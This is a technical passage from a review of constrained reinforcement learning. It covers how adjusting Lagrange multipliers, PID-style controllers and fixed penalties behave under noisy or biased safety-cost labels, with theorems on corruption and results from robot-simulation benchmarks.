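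Friction also moves the solution. The multiplier stops changing when the cost J_C(π) is still above the limit d by τλ. A small τ keeps this excess small but slows convergence. Ding and colleagues' method takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates to bring both the lost reward and the violation below ε, which is about a million updates for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. To remove the remaining violation, they suggest training against a slightly stricter limit.

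Small τ has another drawback when the data are noisy. For policies that rely on fitted estimates of future reward and cost, Ding and colleagues' error bound includes the estimation error divided by τ. Their guarantee sets τ at around ε² and requires squared estimation errors of around ε⁸, or one part in a hundred million for ε = 0.1. Noisy labels increase this error, so more data would be needed to reduce it.

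The second method uses optimistic updates, which adjust each step for how the gradient is changing. Moskovitz and colleagues replace the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the measured excess over the limit has fallen from 2 to 1.5, the multiplier moves as though the excess were 1. It therefore stops rising earlier, which bends the path inward. Ding and colleagues take a trial step and then a real step based on it, and they prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. That factor depends on the problem and could be very close to 1. The proof also assumes that training can start in any situation and that all optimal policies visit any given situation equally often.

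In their small test, with a step size of 0.1 and τ = 0.08, the regularised method's oscillations died out and the optimistic method hardly oscillated. The final policy from an ordinary primal-dual method broke the limit.

Lu and colleagues have since weakened the assumptions and improved the rate. They also add entropy and a penalty on large multipliers, but they show that the policy can track its moving target with only a few updates per multiplier update. With K policy updates per multiplier update and a good starting policy, the total work grows as 1/ε^(2+3/2^K), ignoring logarithms. The rate is 1/ε^3.5 with one policy update and nearly 1/ε² with many. For ε = 0.1, that is about 3,200 and 100 respectively, again ignoring constants. The main theorems assume that training evaluates each policy exactly, which is impossible with sampled labels.

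Their algorithm uses a moving multiplier to find the penalty weight, then holds the final value constant and trains a policy with it. This works because entropy leaves only one best policy for each weight, which removes the ties that made a correct fixed weight useless in the two-style car.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for optimistic training of language models. They assume that some policy meets the safety requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. If training could set the probability of each response directly, the last policy would converge to the solution. A real model has limited parameters and learns from samples, so its last policy only reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size is at most 2/(1 − ρ) times an error term for each update, where ρ is the share of the distance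 to the solution that remains after one update. If training removes 1% of the distance per update, this factor is 200.

| Method | Work needed for error ε | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | About 1/ε⁶ | Some policy is strictly under the limit; every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | Grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but with an unknown constant | Also: training can start anywhere; optimal policies share one pattern of visits |
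| One policy update per multiplier update, Lu and colleagues | About 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 from a good start | Some policy is strictly under the limit; exact evaluation |
| Optimistic, for language models, Li and colleagues | Distance shrinks by a constant factor, down to a residual | Room to spare under the limit; bounded rewards; full-support reference model |

Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. Ordinary training ended with worse safety scores, while the optimistic version met the safety requirement. The scores came from the same reward and cost models, so the experiment compares how well the two methods optimise those models. It provides little evidence about mistakes in the human labels behind them.

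These theorems guarantee convergence to the solution of the problem as measured, so they don't protect against systematic label errors. If the labels are systematically wrong, a more stable method reaches the wrong solution more reliably.

### Treating the multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analyze the same oscillations by treating training as a feedback control system, with the multiplier as the control input and the cost limit as the target. The ordinary update adds up all past excesses over the limit, which is called integral control. The sum keeps growing until the cost falls to the limit, so the multiplier peaks too late. In the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as it does in the circling example.

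Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative rule, or PID, which controls much industrial machinery:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the latest measured cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ, which the rule keeps at zero or above. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell. Each K sets the strength of its term. The rule is essentially the ordinary update when K_P = K_D = 0.

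Suppose the limit is two collisions and the car has four in one period and three in the next. With only the integral term (K_I = 0.1), the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.3 even though the driving is already improving. Adding a proportional term (K_P = 0.2) gives 0.6 and then 0.5, so the penalty starts higher and falls with the cost. The proportional term adds friction to the equations of motion. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

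When only the multiplier uses optimistic updates, it is a proportional-integral controller with two equal gains, because adding up 2g_t − g_{t−1} over many updates gives the sum of all the gradients plus the latest one, apart from a starting term. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that optimism on one side alone can fail to make the last iterate converge. The circling example shows why, since equal gains cancel the outward growth but do not pull the pair inward, as a larger proportional gain does. In one of their tests, Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 1 with K_I = 0.01, so the ratio of proportional to integral gain was a hundred times that of the optimistic update.

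Stooke and colleagues also found that when the multiplier adjusted slowly, the cost swung widely and for a long time. Raising the integral gain, K_I, made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the robots then earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and they attribute the lower reward to these jumps. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier held fairly steady despite the noise, and the robot kept learning its task. Their implementation smooths the proportional and derivative terms because both react directly to noisy cost estimates.

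The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards and costs. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by ten, the controller behaved as though its gains were ten times smaller. They corrected this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient.

Scale errors in the labels have a similar effect. If half of all violations go unreported, each unit of the multiplier has half its normal effect on the policy, and the tally includes only half of the resulting change. On the curve 2c − c², this reduces a from 0.5 to 0.125, so the loop corrects itself four times more slowly. If the labels count every violation twice, the loop is four times faster. A multiplier with η = 1 is well within the stable range when the labels are correct, but with double counting the swings never die out, even if the policy adapts instantly.

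Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to make the gains easier to choose. They argue that a multiplier that reacts to raw cost measurements amplifies the noise in them. Their controller continuously estimates the total disturbance to the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, and cancels it when setting the multiplier. It also replaces the limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit.

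The controller is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, with linked gains and an extra term for the target's acceleration. Much of the improvement seems to come from the moving target. On a simulated racing-car task, the measured cost exceeded the limit during 33% of training with the full method, 65% without the moving target, 79% with PID and 84% with the ordinary multiplier.

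Noisy labels could still make this controller more aggressive when it should respond more slowly. It sets the speed of its running estimate from the largest ratio so far between changes in the measured costs, and noise inflates such ratios. The controller also cannot distinguish a lasting error in the labels from a real change in behaviour.

A single limit on average cost allows a policy to be very safe in most places and dangerous in a few, so other researchers give each situation its own multiplier. They can do this with a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs a penalty weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oscillation worse. Networks generalise, so an excessive penalty near a hazard spreads to safe places nearby. When the policy starts avoiding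 a hazard, the network is trained on fewer examples of it and may stop penalising it.

Their method adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately and so compensates for the multiplier's delay. It also trains the network to match the target max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted future cost from a situation and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. On eight robot tasks, this gave steadier training than the usual gradient updates. The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that the problem is convex in the policy, which it rarely is for neural-network policies.

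False alarms could be especially harmful in this design because its basic form allows no future cost from any starting situation. If the labels wrongly mark as unsafe a place that every route passes through, no policy can meet the requirement, and the target for that multiplier rises at every update. The experiments used a tolerance of 0.1 instead of zero to avoid overcautious policies, and this also leaves some room for false alarms.

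### Adding noise to the labels

A simple calculation shows how far random errors can push the multiplier. The figures below come from algebra on the invented car with the curve 2c − c², not from an experiment. Assume that the policy adapts fully after each change in the multiplier. Let e be the random error in the measured cost and s² its variance. Close to the solution, each update gives:

new gap = (1 − ηa) × old gap + ηe

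The gap is λ − λ*. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression. Each update keeps a fraction of the old gap and adds a new random error. In the long run, the variance of the multiplier is:

ηs² / (a(2 − ηa))

When the multiplier moves, the true cost moves a times as far. A correct label is 1 for an unsafe trip and 0 for a safe one, so at a true cost of 0.2 its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With 100 labels per update, s² is 0.16/100 = 0.0016. This noise is present even when every label is correct, because the labels cover only a sample of trips.

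The table gives the standard deviation of the true cost around the limit of 0.2. The delay column assumes the measured cost comes from the previous policy, and the last column adds a proportional term with K_P = 1.

| Multiplier step η | Labels per update | Ordinary update | With a delay of one update | With a proportional gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.080 |
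| 1 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.098 | 0.163 |

With a small step and many labels, the cost stays within about 0.01 of the limit nearly all the time. With a step of 1 and ten labels, it varies by about 0.07, so a final policy with a true cost of 0.3 would not be unusual. However large the swings are, the final policy is above the limit about half the time, because the loop centres the cost on the limit.

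A proportional term suppresses regular oscillation, but it also passes each random error straight into the penalty. The last column shows that this roughly quadruples the effect of noise at the small step size, which is a good reason for the smoothing that Stooke and colleagues apply. Optimistic updates amplify noise less at small steps, where their proportional gain is small. They add only about 7% to the swings at η = 0.1, but more than double them at η = 1.

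For small steps, the multiplier's variance depends on the step size divided by the number of labels per update. Updating ten times as often, with a tenth of the labels and a tenth of the step size, leaves the swings about the same. Designers with few labels can therefore compensate with a smaller step size, but the multiplier then takes longer to correct real violations.

Zero-mean label noise increases s². If a faulty sensor adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every label, s² doubles and the swings grow by about 40%, from 0.006 to 0.009 in the first row. Random flips mainly move the centre of the swings. At a flip rate of 10%, the swings in true cost stay close to 0.006 but centre on 0.125 instead of 0.2. This shift is more than ten times the size of the swings, so with a well-tuned multiplier the bias from flipped labels matters far more than their randomness.

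Errors that last for a while fall between noise and bias. At η = 0.1, the loop has a memory of about 20 updates. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high for that long, the true cost falls by about 0.064, most of the drop a permanent offset would cause. Independent errors largely cancel over the same period.

Noise matters more when the limit is strict. With a limit of 0.01, the 100 labels in each update contain one unsafe trip on average, and often none. With the same η and a, the true cost then varies by about 0.0016, which is 16% of the limit, compared with 3% when the limit is 0.2.

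The calculation is optimistic in some respects. A policy that learns slowly acts like a longer delay, which enlarges the swings and can make the loop unstable at step sizes that look safe here. The formula also ignores that the multiplier cannot go below zero. If λ* is close to zero, this limit cuts off the downward swings but not the upward ones, so noise makes the average penalty too high and the policy too cautious. The largest figures in the table are only rough, because a swing of 0.16 around 0.2 would often take the cost close to zero, its minimum.

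Noisy labels disturb the policy's gradient in both designs, but they destabilise the multiplier only when safety is a separate constraint. Suppose that five trips out of ten happen to be unsafe when the true rate is 0.2. With η = 1, the measured excess of 0.3 raises the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.9, and the best policy for that weight has a cost of only 0.05. The next several updates have to undo this. Under a fixed penalty, the same ten labels spoil one policy update, but the penalty weight stays the same and the next batch trains the policy towards the same goal. Small policy steps then average the errors out.

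### When the cost estimate is biased

Many systems train a network called a critic to predict the future cost of an action, and the policy learns from these predictions instead of directly from the labels. Some systems also use the critic's average prediction to decide whether the policy is over the limit. In those systems, an error in the critic distorts both the direction of the policy's updates and the size of the penalty.

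Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, ran into this problem with simulated robots that navigate by camera. They call bias "doubly important" when the same estimate both trains the policy and sets the multiplier. The bias kept their robots from learning safe policies, and standard techniques for reducing it did not help. They solved the problem by updating the multiplier from the actual costs of each training episode, while the policy continued to learn from the critic.

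The car example shows why this repair works. If a critic that estimates half of the true cost also sets the multiplier, the true cost is 0.4, the same as when half of all violations go unreported, compared with 0.6 under the fixed penalty. If the multiplier is set from actual costs instead, it keeps rising until the true cost is 0.2. It is then 3.2, twice its usual value, which exactly offsets the critic's error.

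The separate constraint can therefore correct a uniform error in the policy's training signal, as long as the tally used to update the multiplier is accurate. It cannot correct a critic that misses only some hazards, for the same reason it cannot correct labels that consistently miss certain hazards.

Hogewind and colleagues could rely on actual episode costs because the simulator recorded every violation correctly. With wrong labels, the recorded costs are wrong, and the critic learns from the same records. Even with correct records, the results depended on how fast the multiplier adjusted. On one task with a four-legged robot, the average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot considerably safer but reduced its reward somewhat.

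## Do the theorems say that corrupted costs do more damage than corrupted rewards?

Many theorems about unreliable feedback assume an opponent who alters the rewards or costs while a system is still learning. Some of their guarantees hold under any change to the rewards but weaken with every change to the costs, which seems to make a separate constraint the more fragile design. But in most of these theorems the costs really change, whereas a wrong label misreports a cost that has stayed the same.

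### Regret and violation

The theorems describe a learner that acts over T rounds. In each round it picks a policy, earns a reward and incurs a cost. Its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight from those whose average cost over all rounds stays within a set limit. Cumulative violation is the amount by which the learner's total cost exceeds what the limit allows over all rounds. Positive violation sums the excess only from rounds that break the limit, so a safe round cannot cancel an unsafe one.

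The car with two driving styles had a limit of two collisions a year, and the moving multiplier made it alternate between four and none. Its cumulative violation never rose above two, but its positive violation reached 100 after 100 years. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) uses positive violation because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

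A learner succeeds if its regret and violation are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, a regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and this average keeps shrinking as T grows.

Without a cost limit, a learner can keep regret to order √T even when an opponent sets the rewards. Suppose one of two routes gives a reward of 1 each day and the other gives nothing, and the opponent tosses a coin to decide which. Over 10,000 days, any learner collects about 5,000. The better route in hindsight gives about 5,040, but only by luck, so the regret is about 40. If the opponent favours one route more consistently, the learner can shift towards it. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) note in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that a standard algorithm called Exp3 keeps regret to about √(KT) with K actions.

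### When an opponent changes the costs

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can always keep both regret and violation sublinear if an opponent can also change the costs. Their proof uses a two-action game, which the table presents as a driving problem. Costs are measured relative to the limit, so the average cost must be zero or less.

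| | Clear day | Icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost +1 |
| Drive carefully | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

Suppose the first 100 days are icy. The season may end there, or 100 clear days may follow. If it ends there, driving fast on more than half of the days breaks the limit. If clear days follow, driving fast every day earns 200 and is permitted, because its costs average zero. The next table assumes that the learner drives fast on every clear day.

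| Share of icy days driven fast | Violation if the season ends on day 100 | Regret if it ends on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

A longer season scales up both columns, so at least one grows in proportion to T. The learner cannot avoid this because later costs determine whether its earlier driving was permissible.

The opponent in the proof sends icy days for as long as the learner's overall share of fast driving is above three quarters, then an equal number of clear days. A learner that stays above that share breaks the limit forever, and one that drops below it will repeatedly reach points where it has earned at most 7/8 a day, while the best permitted policy would have earned 1.

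A fixed penalty doesn't solve this problem, because a learner can have low regret in the penalised score and still break the limit or lose most of its reward. Mannor and colleagues remark that merging reward and cost would make the problem much simpler, and a learner can keep its regret in the penalised score to order √T. But if the penalty weight is just below 1, fast driving scores higher on icy days, and the car is 100 over the limit on day 100. If the weight is just above 1, a car that adapts perfectly drives carefully on all the icy days, and by day 200 it has earned a reward of 0 instead of 200.

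Mannor and colleagues show that the learner can match the best permitted policy in the long run if the opponent can change only the rewards. The set of permitted policies then stays the same, so later rounds cannot make past choices permissible. Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) extend this to CMDPs in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. They achieve sublinear regret and sublinear positive violation with arbitrary rewards when the costs come from a fixed distribution.

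The impossibility also depends on comparing the learner with a policy that meets the limit only on average. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, avoid it by requiring the comparison policy to stay within its budget over shorter windows. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports that existing algorithms can handle even adversarial costs if the comparison policy must meet the limit in every round and the learner sees the exact cost function after each round. They then keep regret to order √T and positive violation to order √T log T. In the driving example, the every-round requirement rules out comparing the learner with a car that always drives fast on ice.

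### Paying in proportion to the changes

An opponent that changes the costs only occasionally does less damage. Stradi and colleagues measure the changes with a corruption level, C. For costs, it is the smallest total distance between each round's average costs and any single set of fixed costs:

C = min over g of Σ_t ‖ḡ_t − g‖₁

Here ḡ_t lists the average cost of every action in every situation in round t, and g is the fixed reference. Suppose speeding through one junction has an average cost of 0.1 on 950 days and 0.5 on 50 days, and nothing else changes. The best reference value is 0.1, so C is 50 × 0.4 = 20. Random variation around a stable average adds nothing to C.

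In their CMDP paper, Stradi and colleagues calculate a similar figure for rewards and let C be the larger of the two. When C is known, the algorithm can allow for corruption in its estimates. After n tries of an action, ordinary sampling error is about 1/√n, and corruption can shift the average by at most C/n. The algorithm adds these allowances, plus a small term C/T, to its reward estimates and subtracts them from its cost estimates. It then picks the most rewarding policy that appears to meet the limit. With high probability, the best permitted policy remains among its options. The errors shrink roughly as 1/√t + C/t and sum to about 2√T + C ln T over T rounds. Regret and positive violation are therefore both of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem.

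If C is unknown, the method runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess at C (2, 4, 8 and so on). A master algorithm learns which copy to follow, and the bounds stay at order √T + C. To compare the copies, the master algorithm uses a fixed penalty on positive violation. With a large enough weight, this penalty provably outweighs any reward gained by breaking the limit, because it applies only to cost above the limit, whereas the ordinary fixed penalty applies to all cost.

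The asymmetry between rewards and costs appears in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026), which studies bandits, decision problems with a choice of actions but no changing situations. Its C counts only changes to the costs, and the rewards can change arbitrarily without raising the bounds beyond order √T. The table again ignores logarithms and constants.

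| Costs that the learner sees | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Those of all actions | √T + C | √T + C |
| Only that of the chosen action | √T + C√T | √T + C |

With T = 10,000 and C = 20, the regret figure is 120 in the first row and 2,100 in the second. The difference comes from actions the learner rarely tries. The algorithm starts by trying each action about √T times (100 here), so corruption can distort an action's estimated cost by C/√T, which adds up to C√T over T rounds. If the algorithm tried each action 1,000 times instead, the regret figure would fall from 2,100 to 1,200, but the violation figure would rise from 120 to 1,020.

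Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when the learner receives only the chosen action's cost, but they have not proved it. The earlier CMDP algorithm also receives only the costs of chosen actions and still achieves a bound of √T + C, although its C includes changes to the rewards. The factor of √T therefore seems to come from combining arbitrary rewards with limited feedback.

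### How the safety margin limits the damage

These bounds assume that some strategy always stays under the limit. In the bandit paper, the safety margin ρ is how far below the limit the safest strategy stays in its worst round. Costs relative to the limit lie between −1 and 1, so ρ is at most 1.

The margin gives a guarantee even when an opponent changes the costs without restriction. The best policy in hindsight may exceed the limit by as much as 1 in a bad round. Suppose the learner follows that policy with probability ρ/(1+ρ) and the safe strategy the rest of the time. Its expected excess in any round is then at most:

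ρ/(1+ρ) × 1 − 1/(1+ρ) × ρ = 0

The mixture meets the limit in every round, so a learner can compete with it. If rewards are never negative, its reward is at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward. Stradi and colleagues use this argument to explain how earlier algorithms guarantee that fraction, up to sublinear regret, while keeping cumulative violation sublinear. The fraction is one half when ρ = 1, one sixth when ρ = 0.2 and about 5% when ρ = 0.05. In the driving example, careful driving is always 1 below the limit, so the mixture uses fast driving half the time.

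The same mixing argument explains how their own algorithm handles limited corruption. When the learner sees all costs, corruption can make the best policy appear to exceed the limit by up to 2C/t in round t. Mixing in enough of the safe strategy to remove this excess lowers the reward by at most 2C/(ρt). Over T rounds, this adds about (2C/ρ) log T to the regret. With C = 20, the factor 2C/ρ is 200 when ρ = 0.2 and 2,000 when ρ = 0.02. Their bound on violation doesn't contain ρ, so a small margin increases only the regret bound.

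A small margin weakens the regret guarantee even without corruption. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies CMDPs with noisy but unbiased costs. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy, it can avoid all violations with high probability. It starts with that policy and tries others only when a pessimistic estimate of their cost is within the limit. If it knows only the cost of such a policy, it can keep cumulative violation below a constant, however long it trains. In both cases, the main term of the regret bound is inversely proportional to the margin, so halving the margin doubles that term.

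False alarms reduce the measured margin, and enough of them leave no policy that appears safe. The margin in the bandit theorems depends on the worst round, so the assumption fails if every action appears unsafe in just one round. The CMDP theorem for unknown C uses average costs, so one bad round barely changes its margin.

### When only the labels are wrong

In both papers that measure corruption by C, the costs themselves change, and the learner's violation is measured by the changed costs. This makes sense if ice has made a road more dangerous. If a sensor has failed, the road is as dangerous as before, so the violation should be measured by the original costs.

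If every label is 0.1 too low in every round, the measured costs are stable and C is zero. The theorems then guarantee regret and violation of order √T, but only for the measured costs. The true violation can be 0.1 per round, or 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Lasting scale errors and blind spots also leave C at zero.

The learner may be unable to tell a changing cost from a wrong label, which Aggarwal proves with two problems that produce identical readings. Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it drives, and a sensor reports how far it is above the safe speed. In the first world, the safe speed is always 0.5, but the sensor reads 0.1 too high or too low at random. In the second, the sensor is exact, but the safe speed switches at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Driving at 0.5 is ideal in the first world but breaks the limit on half of the days in the second. Driving at 0.4 is always safe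 but gives up 0.1 a day in reward in the first world. The best compromise is a speed of about 0.467, which loses 0.033 a day in reward in the first world and adds an average of 0.033 a day in positive violation in the second. Regret and positive violation therefore cannot both be sublinear, even though the sensor errors average zero.

Cumulative violation is easier to control because rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. Over T rounds, Aggarwal's algorithm keeps regret to order √T and the largest total excess cost in any run of consecutive rounds to order √(T log T). No learner with regret of order √T can avoid the logarithm. A small constant offset in the cost is hard to detect through noise and changes which actions are permitted, whereas a constant added to every reward leaves regret unchanged. The resulting disadvantage for costs is small, since the extra factor, √(log T), is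 about 3 for 10,000 rounds.

The theorems that let rewards change freely also measure the learner's performance by the changed rewards. Gupta and colleagues instead study the case where the true average rewards are fixed and an opponent alters what the learner sees. *CRIMED* (2023), which studies another form of corruption, likewise defines regret by the uncorrupted rewards.

 

In their model, corrupted rewards also reduce the learner's true reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the opponent swaps the two observed rewards with probability one half in each of the first 1,000 rounds. It alters about 500 rounds, so the total corruption is about 500. The actions look identical during that time, so the learner picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about 500 in true reward. Gupta and colleagues use this example to prove that regret must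 grow in proportion to the corruption, even if the learner knows the amount. Exp3 still has regret of order √T on the altered rewards, because apparent gains in the altered rounds offset its losses in the unaltered ones.

A short calculation shows how much of the asymmetry remains when the true rewards and costs are fixed and only the labels are wrong. Let E be the total label error, summed over all rounds and actions. Suppose the learner sees the labels of all actions and has the guarantees of the bandit paper. The true costs are one possible reference in the definition of C, so C is at most E. In each round, a policy's true cost exceeds its measured cost by at most that round's label error, so the total positive violation under the true costs is at most the measured total plus E. The best policy under the true costs may appear to exceed the limit by up to E/T per round on average, and mixing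 in a safe strategy to correct this reduces total reward by at most E/ρ. Errors in the reward labels can change the measured difference in total reward between two policies by at most 2E.

| Labels that are wrong | Regret in true reward | True positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | √T + E | √T |
| Cost labels | √T + E/ρ | √T + E |

These are upper bounds, again without constants and logarithms. Corrupted rewards now do damage too, but under a separate constraint they reduce only reward. Corrupted costs can reduce both safety and reward, and the loss of reward is larger when the safety margin is small. If the error is permanent, E grows in proportion to T, so none of the affected bounds is sublinear.

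This asymmetry is between cost and reward labels within the constrained design, so it does not show that a fixed penalty is safer. Under a fixed penalty, wrong reward labels can also make the policy unsafe. Suppose the car has the trade-off curve 2c − c², a limit of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 1.6, and its reward labels are twice as high as they should be. Under the constraint, the true cost stays at 0.2 because the multiplier doubles to 3.2. Under the fixed penalty, the car maximises 2(2c − c²) − 1.6c and settles at a true cost of 0.6, the same as when half of its violations go unreported.

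## How do adjusting and fixed weights compare on robot benchmarks?

The examples so far used invented curves. Researchers have also tested both designs in robot simulators, on tasks that a neural network learns by trial and error. The labels in these tests are correct, so the results show how reliably each design reaches its target without label errors. The measured trade-off curves also allow rough estimates of the effects of wrong labels.

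### The tasks and their cost signals

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) extended OpenAI's Safety Gym into the set of simulated tasks that much of this research uses. In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box to a target or following a circle. Depending on the task, it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, hits a pillar, touches a fragile vase or crosses a boundary. In the velocity tasks, legged robots earn reward for running fast and incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit.

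The simulator computes these costs from positions and speeds it already has, so it makes no labelling errors. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode (one attempt at the task). When Ji and colleagues trained robots with no safety term, the average cost was about 48 on a goal-reaching task and about 960 on a running task with a four-legged robot.

### Fixed and moving weights on eight tasks

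Spoor and colleagues compared the two designs on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks. For each task, they ran the sweep of 25 fixed weights described earlier, with ten runs per weight, and plotted the average reward and cost over the last 5% of training. They used the smoothed plot to find the weight at which cost crosses the limit, then trained ten runs with that weight, ten with the ordinary moving multiplier and ten with the PID rule. They did this at two limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours.

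The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost with its standard deviation across runs.

| Task and limit | Fixed weight | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8; 8.5 ± 4.8 | 6.6; 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3; 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8; 25.5 ± 1.8 | 22.8; 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7; 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0; 28.1 ± 5.9 | 4.4; 25.4 ± 2.4 | 5.5; 20.4 ± 3.3 |
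| Walker, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132; 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 284 ± 428 | 2,940; 315 ± 191 | 3,366; 387 ± 62 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking can change when the same task has a different cost limit. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary multiplier kept its average cost within the limit in 12, while PID and the fixed weight each did so in 9. Among the methods within the limit, the ordinary multiplier earned the most reward in 7 cases, PID in 6 and the fixed weight in 2. In the remaining case, the goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

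The methods differ more in the size of their violations than in the number. The ordinary multiplier never exceeded a limit by more than 2.8. The fixed weight exceeded the limit of 400 by 106 on the Ant task, and PID exceeded the limit of 10 by 17.5 on the goal task.

The fixed weight did no better than this, even though it was chosen using 250 earlier runs per task, and few practitioners could do that many. The moving multiplier needs no such sweep, although someone still has to choose its step size and starting value.

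The fixed weight also produced policies whose cost varied more on the velocity tasks. At the limit of 400, the standard deviation of its cost was between 199 and 428, compared with 35 to 191 for the ordinary multiplier and 25 to 132 for PID. On HalfCheetah, the fixed weight counts as the best method because its average cost was 284, but its standard deviation is so large that at least one of the ten runs must have exceeded 400. A nearly straight trade-off curve between reward and cost would produce this wide spread.

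PID's poor result on the goal task may come from its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with an integral gain of 0.0001. Training collected 1,750 batches of data, so if the multiplier updates once per batch, staying 10 over the limit throughout training raises it by only 1.75. The fixed weight that met the limit was 4.67. Training therefore probably ended before PID's multiplier was high enough.

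Older scores show how much such details matter. In 2023, Ji and colleagues found that PID ended above the limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the ordinary multiplier, although PID spent less of its training far above the limit. On the goal task, nominally the same ordinary multiplier method ended at 1.50 times the limit in their code, 0.77 times in OpenAI's earlier code, and 1.02 times in experiments by Spoor and colleagues.

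### The shapes of the measured curves

The results for the 25 fixed weights also trace the trade-off between reward and cost on each task. On the circle task, reward rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. On the button task, the slope is roughly constant. On the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again.

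The Hopper curve has a dent, which the theorem by Paternain and colleagues rules out if training finds the best policies. The dent probably comes from imperfect training or from averaging over runs. These plots show what one algorithm achieved, so they only estimate the true trade-off. In a preliminary test on the circle task, a different learning algorithm gave a differently shaped curve.

The weights that Spoor and colleagues selected ranged from 0.07 to 7.95, a factor of more than 100. Their code rescales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so differences in units do not explain this range. Even on a single task, the right weight depends heavily on the limit. On the goal task, it was 2.31 for a limit of 25 and 4.67 for a limit of 10.

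### Results on a newer benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs on graphics processors, which makes much longer training practical. Its costs are also exact. In the navigation tasks, the cost grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard. In another task, a six-legged robot incurs a cost whenever certain feet touch the floor.

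Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting and a cost limit of 25. Their fixed-penalty method subtracted cost from reward with a weight of 1 on every task. The table's last column counts the settings in which a method earned the most reward of the eight tested while staying within the limit.

| Method | Within the limit, out of 24 settings | Largest excess over the limit | Best safe reward |
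|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 393 | 1 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 23 | 0.3 | 2 |
| PID multiplier | 19 | 1.5 | 1 |

Training with no safety term met the limit in 3 of the 24 settings, so a few of these successes didn't require a safety method. But the moving multipliers were still far more reliable than the fixed weight. On the easiest version of a box-pushing task, the fixed weight and the ordinary multiplier earned almost the same reward (26.9 and 26.6), but the fixed weight had an average safety cost of 151, compared with 18 for the multiplier.

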